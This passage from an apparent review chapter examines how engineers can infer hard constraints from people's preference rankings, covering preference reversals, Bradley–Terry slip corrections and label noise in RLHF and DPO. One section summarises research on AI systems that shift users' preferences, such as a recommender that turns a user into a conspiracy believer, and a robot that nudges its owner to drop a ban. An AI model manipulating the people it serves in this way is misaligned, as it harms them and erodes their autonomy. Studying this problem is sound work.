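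The researchers then left out one laptop at a time, refitted both models, and predicted how the student would rank it against the other 15. For the 46 students, the rules got about 89% of these comparisons right and the weighted sums got about 88.5%. (The original figures are rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.77.) Matching the weighted sums is an achievement because the rules are simpler, but such similar accuracy can't show which process the students used. The test also included only students whose complete rankings, including the laptops later left out, had already fitted a rule well.

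The number 46 is probably too high. In simulations with five attributes and 24 products, where everyone used a weighted sum, the procedure wrongly classified 45% of people as using a rule when a fifth of the comparisons were reversed, and 15% when only 5% were reversed. The real students rated fewer than 24 products. In a harder simulation with eight attributes, the procedure correctly identified weighted sums 35% of the time with 24 products and every time with 64.

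Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) developed a similar method in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* and applied it to 339 people's rankings of smartphones. According to Kohli and Jedidi, about two-thirds of those people used rules that consider one attribute at a time, the same share as among the laptop students. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) instead modelled how buyers screen products before choosing, for instance by requiring every feature to pass a cut-off. Their model comes closest to describing an owner who first rules out every route through the playground and then picks the fastest of the rest.

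Kohli and Jedidi note that the order they infer depends on the range of each attribute. A cut-off shows up in rankings only if some options lie beyond it. If the study had included extremely expensive laptops, buyers might have ranked all of those last and only then considered brand or memory.

### How people explain their choices

Interviews can reveal rules that choices leave ambiguous. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to think aloud while deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Each person judged three pairs, two of which came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers.

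Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature's raw number as misleading. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list mainly once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Seven ignored differences they considered small. On hard comparisons, eight people decided by one prominent feature, and four gave each patient points.

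A weighted sum can express more of this than it may seem:

- "Has dependents" can replace the number of dependents, and "has waited over five years" can replace the number of years.
- A strict order of priorities needs only sufficiently unequal weights.
- Nearly everyone thought race, gender and religion should not count, which corresponds to a weight of zero.
- Two participants thought that children matter only if they, or the patient, are young, which requires a feature that combines the two facts.

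Ignoring small differences is harder to model. As in Tversky's gambles, it can lead people to choose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a single score per patient can't reproduce.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, and suggest combining rules with weighted sums. Their objection is strongest against models that use the raw features and assume everyone treats those features the same way. An engineer who knew each person's cut-offs could build them into the model, but would first have to learn them. Three difficult comparisons per person are too few to check whether the reasons people gave would predict their other choices.

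The thresholds in these interviews also differed from the courier's in marking where a feature starts or stops mattering, rather than where an option becomes unacceptable. Somebody had to get the kidney, so participants couldn't reject both patients.

### Was the limit never absolute, or was the choice a mistake?

Suppose the courier robot's owner says it must never cross the playground, then picks a route across it that saves 12 minutes. She may not have meant the limit as absolute, or she may have meant it and chosen the route by mistake. An engineer needs to know which, because the first calls for a penalty on crossing and the second for a ban.

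Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which favours the first reading. But they also warn that people who break a value may still be sincere about it. Someone who learns that they have acted against a value may regret the action and keep the value.

The pattern of breaches offers some evidence of whether people are slipping or trading. Random slips should be as common when the shortcut saves 2 minutes as when it saves 20, whereas someone who is trading will cross more often for larger savings. The wheat results look like trading, because among people who stated an absolute limit, approval at the lowest risk fell from 43% when the benefit was certain to 13% when it had a 10% chance. Slips at a constant rate can't produce that drop. Lapses of attention are harder to exclude in the courier's case, because a 2-metre crossing is easier to overlook on a map than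 a 40-metre one. The engineer could highlight the crossing and ask the owner to confirm that she saw it.

Killi and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate a threshold from a steep trade-off, though their own surveys weren't set up for it. Researchers would show one group of owners shortcuts that save up to, say, 10 minutes, and another group shortcuts that save up to 40. If the second group crosses more, at least some owners were making a trade-off. If neither group crosses, the question stays open, because refusals can't prove a ban. Repeating questions would also help, since an owner who crossed by mistake should usually choose the road the next time.

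The most direct approach is to show the owner her rule and her choice and ask which she wants to keep. If she takes back the choice, it was probably a mistake. If she changes the rule, she may never have meant it to cover this case. Baron and Leshner suspect that people who call a value absolute are thinking of a violation of a certain size and likelihood. "Never through the playground" might be short for "never when children could be there", in which case a crossing at midnight would be within the limit she meant.

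A person may also change her mind on reflection. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One had ruled out the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later counted them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

Asking people to state their rules can affect their choices. In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people accepted 36% of the risks to their protected values when they rated the risks first, but only 18% when they stated their values first. The researchers suggest that people who had just stated a value tried to be consistent with it. If an engineer first asks the owner for her rules, the owner may therefore break them less often, and the engineer may not learn whether she would have followed them unprompted.

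## Whether a fixed reward lies behind the answers

In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people who stated their values first accepted half as many risks to those values. If each person has a fixed reward, at least one order of questions measured it inaccurately. But perhaps people have no fixed reward and form their preferences only when asked.

Most methods for learning from rankings assume that the courier's owner has a fixed reward in mind and reports it with occasional errors. Slovic argues that people form many of their preferences only when asked for them. For these preferences, he sides with the umpire in an old baseball joke who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, rather than with the two who call them as they see them or as they are.

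### What a fixed reward buys

Economists call the usual version of the fixed-reward view random-utility theory. It adds a random disturbance to each option's fixed value every time the person chooses, and if the disturbances follow a certain distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot also tries to maximise the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach it.

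The assumption makes errors easy to remove. If an owner picks the better route 73% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers is right more than 99% of the time. The assumption also lets an engineer pool answers from different days, wordings and people. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard way of training language models relies on this assumption when it collects only one answer for each pair.

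Pooling answers fails if the errors are consistently in the same direction. If the map's colours make the playground look like a car park, collecting a thousand answers will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence against a fixed reward comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One student saw these two:

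- Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

On average the bets are worth almost the same, 385 points for A and 386 for B. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's record of the interview, the student chose B all three times. He priced B at 400 points three times, but he priced A at 500, 650 and 550. If he had a fixed reward, his choices would mean B is worth more to him than A, and his prices would mean the opposite.

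Repeating the questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, because he chose the same bet every time and always priced A higher. An engineer who asked only which bet he chose, or only which he priced higher, would have found him consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors could produce such reversals. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that errors reverse some choices and some pairs of prices. To fit the answers of the 173 students in the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The reversals also went mostly one way. Students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. In a small experiment with real winnings and careful instructions, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%.

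Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning. Later experiments that Slovic reviews support this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money.

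### Are comparisons safer than prices?

Preference reversals may be a problem with stated prices rather than with rankings. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, estimated the value of each bet in two ways. When they inferred it from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money, reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. When the same people stated prices, the usual strong pattern of reversals appeared. When people only made choices, those choices varied somewhat around stable preferences, much as random-utility theory predicts.

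However, choices can be consistent with one another and still be skewed in one direction. Slovic describes a problem about two highway-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

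Slovic's explanation is that when people choose, they tend to go by the most important attribute, which is easy to do and justify. Filling in a number makes them weigh one attribute against the other.

This matters for constraints because safety is usually the most important attribute. The courier's owner may pick the road in every comparison because she could defend that choice to anyone. But if the engineer asks how many minutes would make the shortcut equally good, she may say six. Her rankings would then suggest that the shortcut is banned, even though her answer implies only a small penalty for taking it. Loomes and Pogrebna's method wouldn't reveal this conflict, since it only compares choices with other choices.

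Wu's experiment suggests that people can also lose track of what they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Wu concludes that the way researchers ask for preferences shapes them, and that averaging won't remove such errors.

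The result is weaker evidence against a fixed reward than it seems. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen. They also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so the answers in many pairs were probably close in quality. An owner would be more likely to notice if the route presented as her choice ran through a playground.

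### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

Some economists accept that first answers are unreliable but think people have coherent preferences underneath. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this hypothesis, biases affect people in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at considered choices (Sugden, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*). If Plott is right, the engineer should let the owner practise and give more weight to her later answers.

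Preference reversals sometimes disappear. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed, and nine changed at least one answer. Three of those nine did so only after the interviewer showed them how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two students insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

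People learn to be consistent when they are penalized for inconsistency, whether or not they have discovered anything about their own preferences. Experience without penalties seems to have less effect on consistency. Sugden and his collaborators found that violations of standard choice theory often persisted after people had repeated a task for money, sometimes in a market.

Growing consistency also has a rival explanation, which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec call coherent arbitrariness. Something irrelevant may influence a person's first answer, and later answers then stay in line with it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites Ariely and colleagues' finding that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

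Suppose an engineer begins by asking one owner whether saving 5 minutes would justify crossing the playground, and another whether saving 40 would. After a hundred questions, the first owner reliably accepts crossings that save more than 8 minutes, and the second only those that save more than 30. Both have become consistent, but perhaps only with their own first answers. The engineer could test this by randomly assigning many owners to one of the two opening questions. The two groups' average limits should be similar if practice reveals limits that people already had, and should differ if the first question created them.

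Kahneman objected to Plott's hypothesis because it treats rational behaviour as needing no explanation and brings in psychology only for the exceptions. In emails to Sugden, he suggested looking at which of two conflicting answers a person endorses. His example was a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes after considering the lost cash. People who considered the cash first said yes and did not change their answer. This suggests people thought "yes" better expressed what they wanted.

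The method did not resolve a choice between public programmes described either by the lives they would save or by the lives that would be lost. People who saw that their answers conflicted couldn't say which was right. Both observations were informal, but the second is closer to a constraint on harm. An owner who refuses a crossing under one description and allows it under another may have no deeper preference for the engineer to find.

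### Can behaviour separate wishes from errors?

Each of these disputes is about which answers show what a person wants and which show a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't settle this, in five steps:

1. Behaviour depends on a reward and on a "planner", their word for whatever turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and slips.
2. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that no further observation could help.
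3. For any reward whatsoever, some planner turns it into exactly this behaviour. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest.
5. The explanations that people find sensible are longer, because they have to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are.

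Suppose the owner always picks the road. A sensible explanation is that she wants the robot kept out of the playground and chooses accordingly. But she might want the robot in the playground and always choose the opposite of what she wants. This explanation differs from the first only by a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so it is about as short. She might also want nothing and pick the road out of habit.

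Armstrong and Mindermann prove the third and fourth steps, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fifth step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much a sensible explanation would have to contain, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. The argument doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture, since a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

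Asking the owner what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her reply is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. People's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that modest assumptions about rewards and errors will be sufficient when combined with enough data. They note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the owner who always picks the opposite of what she wants. Other researchers have inferred people's preferences together with a specific bias, such as short-sighted planning, by assuming what form the bias takes.

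For a constraint, such assumptions can establish that the owner minds crossings, but not how much. Suppose her considered view is that a crossing is as bad as losing 6 minutes, but she gives the playground double weight whenever she compares routes, so she chooses as if the penalty were 12 minutes. Another owner has no bias and a true penalty of 12 minutes. With β = 1, both reject a shortcut that saves 10 minutes over the road 88% of the time, and their rejection rates also match at every other saving. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a penalty of 12 minutes for both. The highway-safety results make such a bias quite plausible. The engineer could look for it by asking each owner to state a penalty in minutes, but would then have to decide whether to trust the stated penalty or the choices.

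Defenders of fixed rewards can add terms to the model for wording, order and each person's habits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a model might fit the inconsistencies they found. They also think it can be reasonable to treat an answer someone picks in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it. They object to treating all variation this way, because some answers reflect no preference and others depend on the wording. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also suggests that the more kinds of error a model allows, the less the answers can determine the reward.

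### Rewards that change, or that the robot changes

A person's reward may change over time, and the AI system may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward depends on a state of mind that the system can influence. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100, so the total is positive from the third exposure on. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has enough time.

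The system would leave Bob alone if it always used his initial reward. But if it had learned his reward after he became a believer, it would keep him a believer and even draw him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either, because clickbait yields reward immediately.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find flaws in all of them. Some goals reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. One of these requires that every possible version of the person find the system at least as good as not having it. The examples are small and invented, so they don't show how often real systems manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people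 can usually help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count.

Constraints make the problem harder because people sometimes set them against their own later wishes. In another of the examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. A system that treats her latest choice as the best evidence will infer that she has dropped the limit, although she set it for this situation. The courier's owner might likewise forbid the playground in the morning because she knows she gets impatient during the afternoon rush. Rankings collected in the afternoon could accurately record the preferences she meant the rule to override.

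The robot could also gradually lead the owner to relax the ban by reporting, after every delivery, how many minutes the ban added. New rankings would show the change, but not whether the robot had caused it. An engineer could test this by comparing her with owners whose robots don't send such reports.

Keswani and colleagues think that AI should follow changes in preference that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but rankings make the two hard to tell apart. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences capture only the end result of a person's reasoning, so models built on them can't easily distinguish progress from arbitrary change. For example, an owner who lifts her ban because the playground has closed for good gives the same new rankings as one who lifts it because she is tired of the robot's reports.

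### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences, even stable ones, as the target of alignment. It argues that they leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that a single scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable. The paper proposes instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

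If this is right, a rule about playgrounds shouldn't be inferred from the owner's rankings. The rule comes with the job of driving a robot through a town, and the children's parents should have a say in it. It would apply even to an owner who would gladly cross a playground to save one minute.

But the negotiators also have to say what they want, and wording and order can sway them as much as they sway the owner. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that AI shouldn't simply match people's preferences, but warns that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It calls for a non-negotiable floor instead, and accepts that this would overrule many of people's actual preferences.

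Such a floor is a constraint that nobody infers from rankings. It suits a rule against injuring children but is less useful for limits that are up to the owner, such as whether the robot may drive over her lawn. No public standard covers that choice, so her answers may be the only evidence of the limit.

### A settled limit among unsettled tastes

A person can have fixed views on some things and form others only when asked. The owner may never have considered what ten minutes are worth to her, yet have believed for years that vehicles don't belong in playgrounds. If she only has to recall a rule, the wording and order of the questions have less influence on her answer. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one option is clearly better.

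Some bans may still not be settled. People bend limits they have called absolute, and the highway-safety results suggest that asking for a choice can make a trade-off look like a ban. An engineer should test the limit separately from the owner's other preferences, by repeating questions, changing the method and varying the first question. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Source of the limit | Same question repeated | Different methods or wordings | Different first questions |
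|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward with random errors | Answers scatter around one limit | Same limit | Same limit |
| Construction while answering | Answers may be steady or vary | Limits differ, often in a predictable direction | Limits may differ |
| Discovery through practice | Answers become steadier | Differences shrink with practice | Limits converge |
| Coherent arbitrariness | Answers become steadier | Limits may differ at first, then follow earlier answers | Limits stay apart |
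| A settled ban among constructed tastes | Refusals repeat, while other answers may vary | Same refusals, but different values for time | Same refusals |

How the engineer should use the answers also depends on which view is right. If the owner has a fixed penalty of about 12 minutes, more comparisons near that figure will make the estimate more precise. If she arrives at 12 only when she compares routes on a map, the figure depends partly on the question, and the engineer has less reason to rely on it elsewhere. A refusal that she repeats under every method is a safer basis for a constraint, even if the value she puts on a minute changes each time.

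The methods could still agree because they share a bias. Choices, safety labels and written rules all let the owner sound responsible. The engineer could also check whether the owner complains when the robot obeys her rule and a real delivery arrives late.

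## How errors distort the inferred constraint

Even if the owner's ban on the playground is firm, she will sometimes click on the wrong route. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who sometimes picks the playground must find it almost as good as the road, so a program that fits the model to her clicks estimates a fairly small penalty instead of a ban.

Some kinds of error distort the inferred constraint more than others. People waver between nearly equal options and reverse answers by accident. Their errors can also be biased in one direction, or they may judge routes by a different standard from the one built into the program.

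### Wavering between close options

Wavering does the least harm, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for it. If the road is ahead by 1 minute and β = 1, about 80 comparisons give an estimate of that lead with a standard error (a typical chance error) of 0.25 minutes, which shrinks with more comparisons. If the road is ahead by 5 minutes, she rarely wavers, so the same precision takes about 2,400 comparisons.

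As before, the accuracy of the result depends on the engineer's value of β. If that value is twice the true one, every lead the program infers will be half as large as it should be.

### Random slips

Now suppose she never wavers but reverses a share ε of her answers by accident. The engineer asks her to compare the road with a route that takes equally long but crosses the playground. Because of the ban, she means to choose the road every time, so she actually chooses it with probability 1 − ε. The program solves the Bradley–Terry formula for the lead that would produce this rate. With β = 1, that lead is

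ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The lead is ln 19, or 2.94 minutes, if she makes mistakes 5% of the time, and ln 4, or 1.39 minutes, if she makes them 20% of the time. Both routes take the same time, so the program reports the whole lead as the penalty for crossing. At the 5% error rate, the robot will cross the playground whenever that saves 3 minutes.

Slips do much less damage to ordinary preferences. If the better route is ahead by d minutes, she chooses it with probability

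ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + exp(−d)).

The table shows what lead the program infers when it ignores the slips.

| True lead | 1% slips | 5% slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 3 minutes | 2.82 | 2.28 | 1.22 |
| 5 minutes | 4.08 | 2.82 | 1.36 |
| 10 minutes | 4.59 | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Ban | 4.60 | 2.94 | 1.39 |

If 5% of answers are slips, the model underestimates a lead of 1 minute by about a tenth and a lead of 5 minutes by almost half, and it infers a penalty of about 3 minutes where there is actually a ban. A few slips make little difference when the true lead is 1 minute, because the model already predicts the worse choice 27% of the time. When the true lead is 10 minutes, the model predicts the worse choice almost never, so a single slip in a hundred answers looks like strong evidence that the lead is much smaller.

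Asking about faster shortcuts raises the inferred penalty, but only up to a point. Suppose the engineer asks equally often about shortcuts that are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes faster than the road. With 5% slips, the program infers a penalty of 9.3 minutes. With 20% slips, it infers 7.1 minutes, so the robot will take the shortcut that saves 8 minutes, even though she refused it four times out of five.

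The engineer could spot the problem by plotting her refusal rate against the saving. Because slips don't depend on the saving, the rate stays at 95%, whereas someone with a penalty of 9.3 minutes would refuse the 8-minute saving only about 79% of the time.

Her answers to a repeated question can differ because she slips or because she wavers between close options, so response instability is not the same as the slip rate ε. If she slips 5% of the time and never wavers, two answers to the same question differ 9.5% of the time. They differ 39% of the time if she never slips but the routes are only 1 minute apart, and using that 39% as the slip rate would badly overestimate ε. To estimate ε, the engineer needs questions with obvious answers, like the uncontroversial kidney comparisons of Boerstler and colleagues, where people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. At a slip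 rate of 1%, a ban would look like a lead of 4.6 minutes.

### Adding a slip rate to the model

The obvious remedy is to tell the program how often people slip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction of this kind for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. If L is the usual training loss for an answer and L′ is the loss for the opposite answer, the corrected loss is

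((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).

This subtracts the average effect of the reversed answers. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero because the answers are random and carry no information. The guide suggests that error rates between 5% and 20% cover most real data.

With the right slip rate, the program no longer has to explain every slip by weakening the ban, but it still can't easily tell a ban from a moderate penalty. In the example with two equally fast routes, if she slips 5% of the time, she chooses the road with probability 0.944 under a 5-minute penalty and 0.950 under a ban. The engineer needs roughly 5,500 comparisons for this difference to be twice its standard error.

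That calculation assumes the engineer knows the slip rate exactly. A 5-minute penalty with a slip rate of 4.4% and a ban with a slip rate of 5% both give a probability of 0.950, so even unlimited answers to this question can't distinguish them.

In small samples, a single click can change the inferred penalty substantially. Suppose the engineer sets the slip rate at 5% and collects 100 answers. If she picks the playground 5 times, the best-fitting penalty is infinite. If she picks it 6 times, the best fit is 4.5 minutes, and if she picks it 7 times, it is 3.8 minutes.

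Offering a larger saving works far better, as it does with an owner who never errs. If a shortcut saves 5 minutes over the road, an owner with a 5-minute penalty chooses the road half the time, while an owner with a ban chooses it 95% of the time. About a dozen answers will usually show whether she has a penalty or a ban.

### How near-certain answers affect other predictions

Slips on questions about the playground can also distort what the program learns about other preferences, because the lead inferred by the Bradley–Terry model is most sensitive to small changes in agreement when answers are nearly unanimous. An increase in agreement from 73% to 74% raises the inferred lead by 0.05, while an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70.

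For example, suppose the engineer compares each of two roads with the playground shortcut 100 times, but never compares the roads with each other. The owner likes both roads equally and always means to reject the shortcut, but she picks it by mistake once over the first road and three times over the second. The program infers that the roads lead the shortcut by 4.60 and 3.48. Because of the two extra mistakes, it predicts that she'll prefer the first road to the second 75% of the time, even though she likes them equally.

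In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. The proof covers a broad class of response models, including the bell-curve version, and applies to small changes from any source, such as slips.

Their experiment supports the theory only in part. They trained a language model, Llama 3, on invented answers about whether it preferred dogs, cats or birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no question compared the first with the third. The rate at which the second beat the third varied between datasets. Fairly small changes in the data could swing the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. But some large swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's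 existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible.

They describe a choice between modelling strong preferences accurately, which makes other predictions fragile, and deliberately modelling those preferences as weaker. The accurate approach may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area. Rankings of three or more options are less sensitive but take more work to collect.

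### Experiments with wrong answers

Few experiments test how wrong answers affect an inferred constraint, and two recent ones involve simulated robots. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns a score for stored trajectories from preferences, without safety labels. Flipping some of the preferences made the score worse but never invalidated the method's safety certificate, probably because the certificate relies on safety labels.

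However, a version that used labels alone was safe on only 11 to 13 of 15 tasks, depending on how many labels it had. With 100 labels, which tasks were safe also depended on which trajectories were randomly chosen for labeling. Of the tasks that were safe under at least one of two such choices, on average only 61% were safe under both. Someone with a single set of labels couldn't tell which tasks had failed.

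Li and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 30% of the preferences they used to train PbCRL. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true costs, which reflects how far one set would have to shift to match the other. With no errors in the Goal task, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard Bradley–Terry method. Both distances grew as the errors increased, and both methods became markedly worse at 30%. PbCRL stayed closer to the true costs with up to 10% of preferences wrong.

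The slip formula suggests that wrong safety labels would distort the inferred constraint in a similar way. If 5% of labels are wrong, the cost that best explains the labels on a clearly unsafe trip is 2.94, no matter how unsafe the trip was. This would add to the tendency to underestimate rare, large costs.

Most other experiments train language models and measure the quality of their answers. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) swapped the better and worse answers in 5% to 30% of a dataset's comparisons. They trained a small model on the altered data using six methods, and compared its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model trained on the original data. As the swaps rose from 5% to 30%, the win rates of four methods fell from 47–52% to 27–39%. The win rate of their own method, PLC-DPO, fell only from 67% to 62%. But it reached 71% with 20% of the comparisons swapped, and the test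 had only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

PLC-DPO compares each label with the preference the model has learned so far. If the two agree, training reinforces the label. If they clearly conflict, training mostly reverses it, and if the model has no clear preference, training treats the pair as closer to a tie. In a larger model, with 5% of comparisons swapped, the method put 26.5% of its weight on reversing labels. Cho and colleagues caution that this isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, since the original data also contain errors and ambiguous pairs.

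Reversing surprising answers is risky when a program is learning constraints. If the courier's owner refuses a hundred crossings and then allows one so the courier can bring medicine to a sick child, the program may mistake her exception for an error and count it as another refusal.

Models seem to rank replies by safety correctly despite many errors in the training labels, when the test covers only the order of the replies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on comparisons labelled with how much better one reply was than the other. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the model on correct comparisons. Accuracy on safety questions was 89.7% with no random labels, 88.5% with 25%, 87.8% with 50% and 74.3% with 75%.

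Replacing a label with a random one is milder than flipping it, because a random label on the seven-point scale falls on the wrong side three times in seven. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of all labels. Accuracy can also be good even when costs are badly underestimated, as in the Button task.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the true preferences and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. Below an error rate of 30%, a 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong.

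Gao and colleagues also found that random slips and wavering did about equal harm at the same overall error rate. This is consistent with the slip derivation, because they measured how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's, not the size of a penalty.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. They trained ten reward models on it. For about 25% of the pairs, the models on average favoured the reply the person had rejected. A new model trained only on the most suspect pairs did worse than chance, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved it.

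*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the error rate in the same dataset at 39%. If all these errors were random, a ban would appear as a penalty of only 0.45. But the paper argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and the earlier study supports this. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the pairs again, it agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest preferences, but on only 54.4% of the pairs that the ten models rated almost equally. One of the strong preferences was for refusing to give out a singer's home address. Errors may therefore be much rarer for clear-cut constraints than the overall rate suggests.

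*Label smoothing*, a common remedy for bad labels, has the same effect as slips because it trains a model as if a small share of every answer were reversed. Wang and colleagues found that it improved a reward model trained on the strongest preferences, which otherwise learned superficial patterns. But with 5% smoothing, the best-fitting lead is 2.94 even if the owner never makes a mistake.

### Errors that lean one way

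Collecting more answers doesn't remove a consistent bias. If crossings look trivial on a small map and the owner judges them 4 minutes too leniently, the engineer will infer a penalty of about 8 minutes instead of the true 12, however often they ask.

When a robot may hurt someone, understating the penalty is more dangerous than exaggerating it, which mostly wastes the owner's time. The inconsistent raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues tended to understate it.

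If the lean in the errors depends on something visible, a program may be able to learn it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as length to estimate the chance of reversal for each pair of chatbot replies. In its tests, ordinary DPO lost quality quickly as reversals became more common, while the new method held steady. But those tests used artificial reversals, so the estimated chances could be checked against the true ones. A real owner's choices alone can't show whether the map misleads her or short crossings really bother her less.

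A consistent bias also affects safety labels differently from accidental mistakes. Suppose she accepts routes with up to 15 metres of playground, but mislabels one in ten unacceptable routes as acceptable. At every distance above 15 metres, nine in ten labels are still correct, so a majority vote gives the right threshold. But if the map makes 20 metres look like 15, she will consistently accept routes with 20 metres of playground, and the majority vote will give a threshold of 20 metres.

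### Judging the decision or the result

So far the program has correctly assumed that she compares the total reward of each route. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge decisions instead. It measures decisions by *regret*, which is how much a robot's choices reduced the reward it could expect, compared with the best choices available. The best available decision has no regret even if it turns out badly.

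In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the prize is 9, the risk is worth −0.5 and the safe option is better. Someone who ranks results by the amount won or lost, without error, puts winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so the ranking can't show what the robot should do. Someone who ranks by regret prefers both risky results to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both risky results when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best behaviour in the environment they come from, even without errors.

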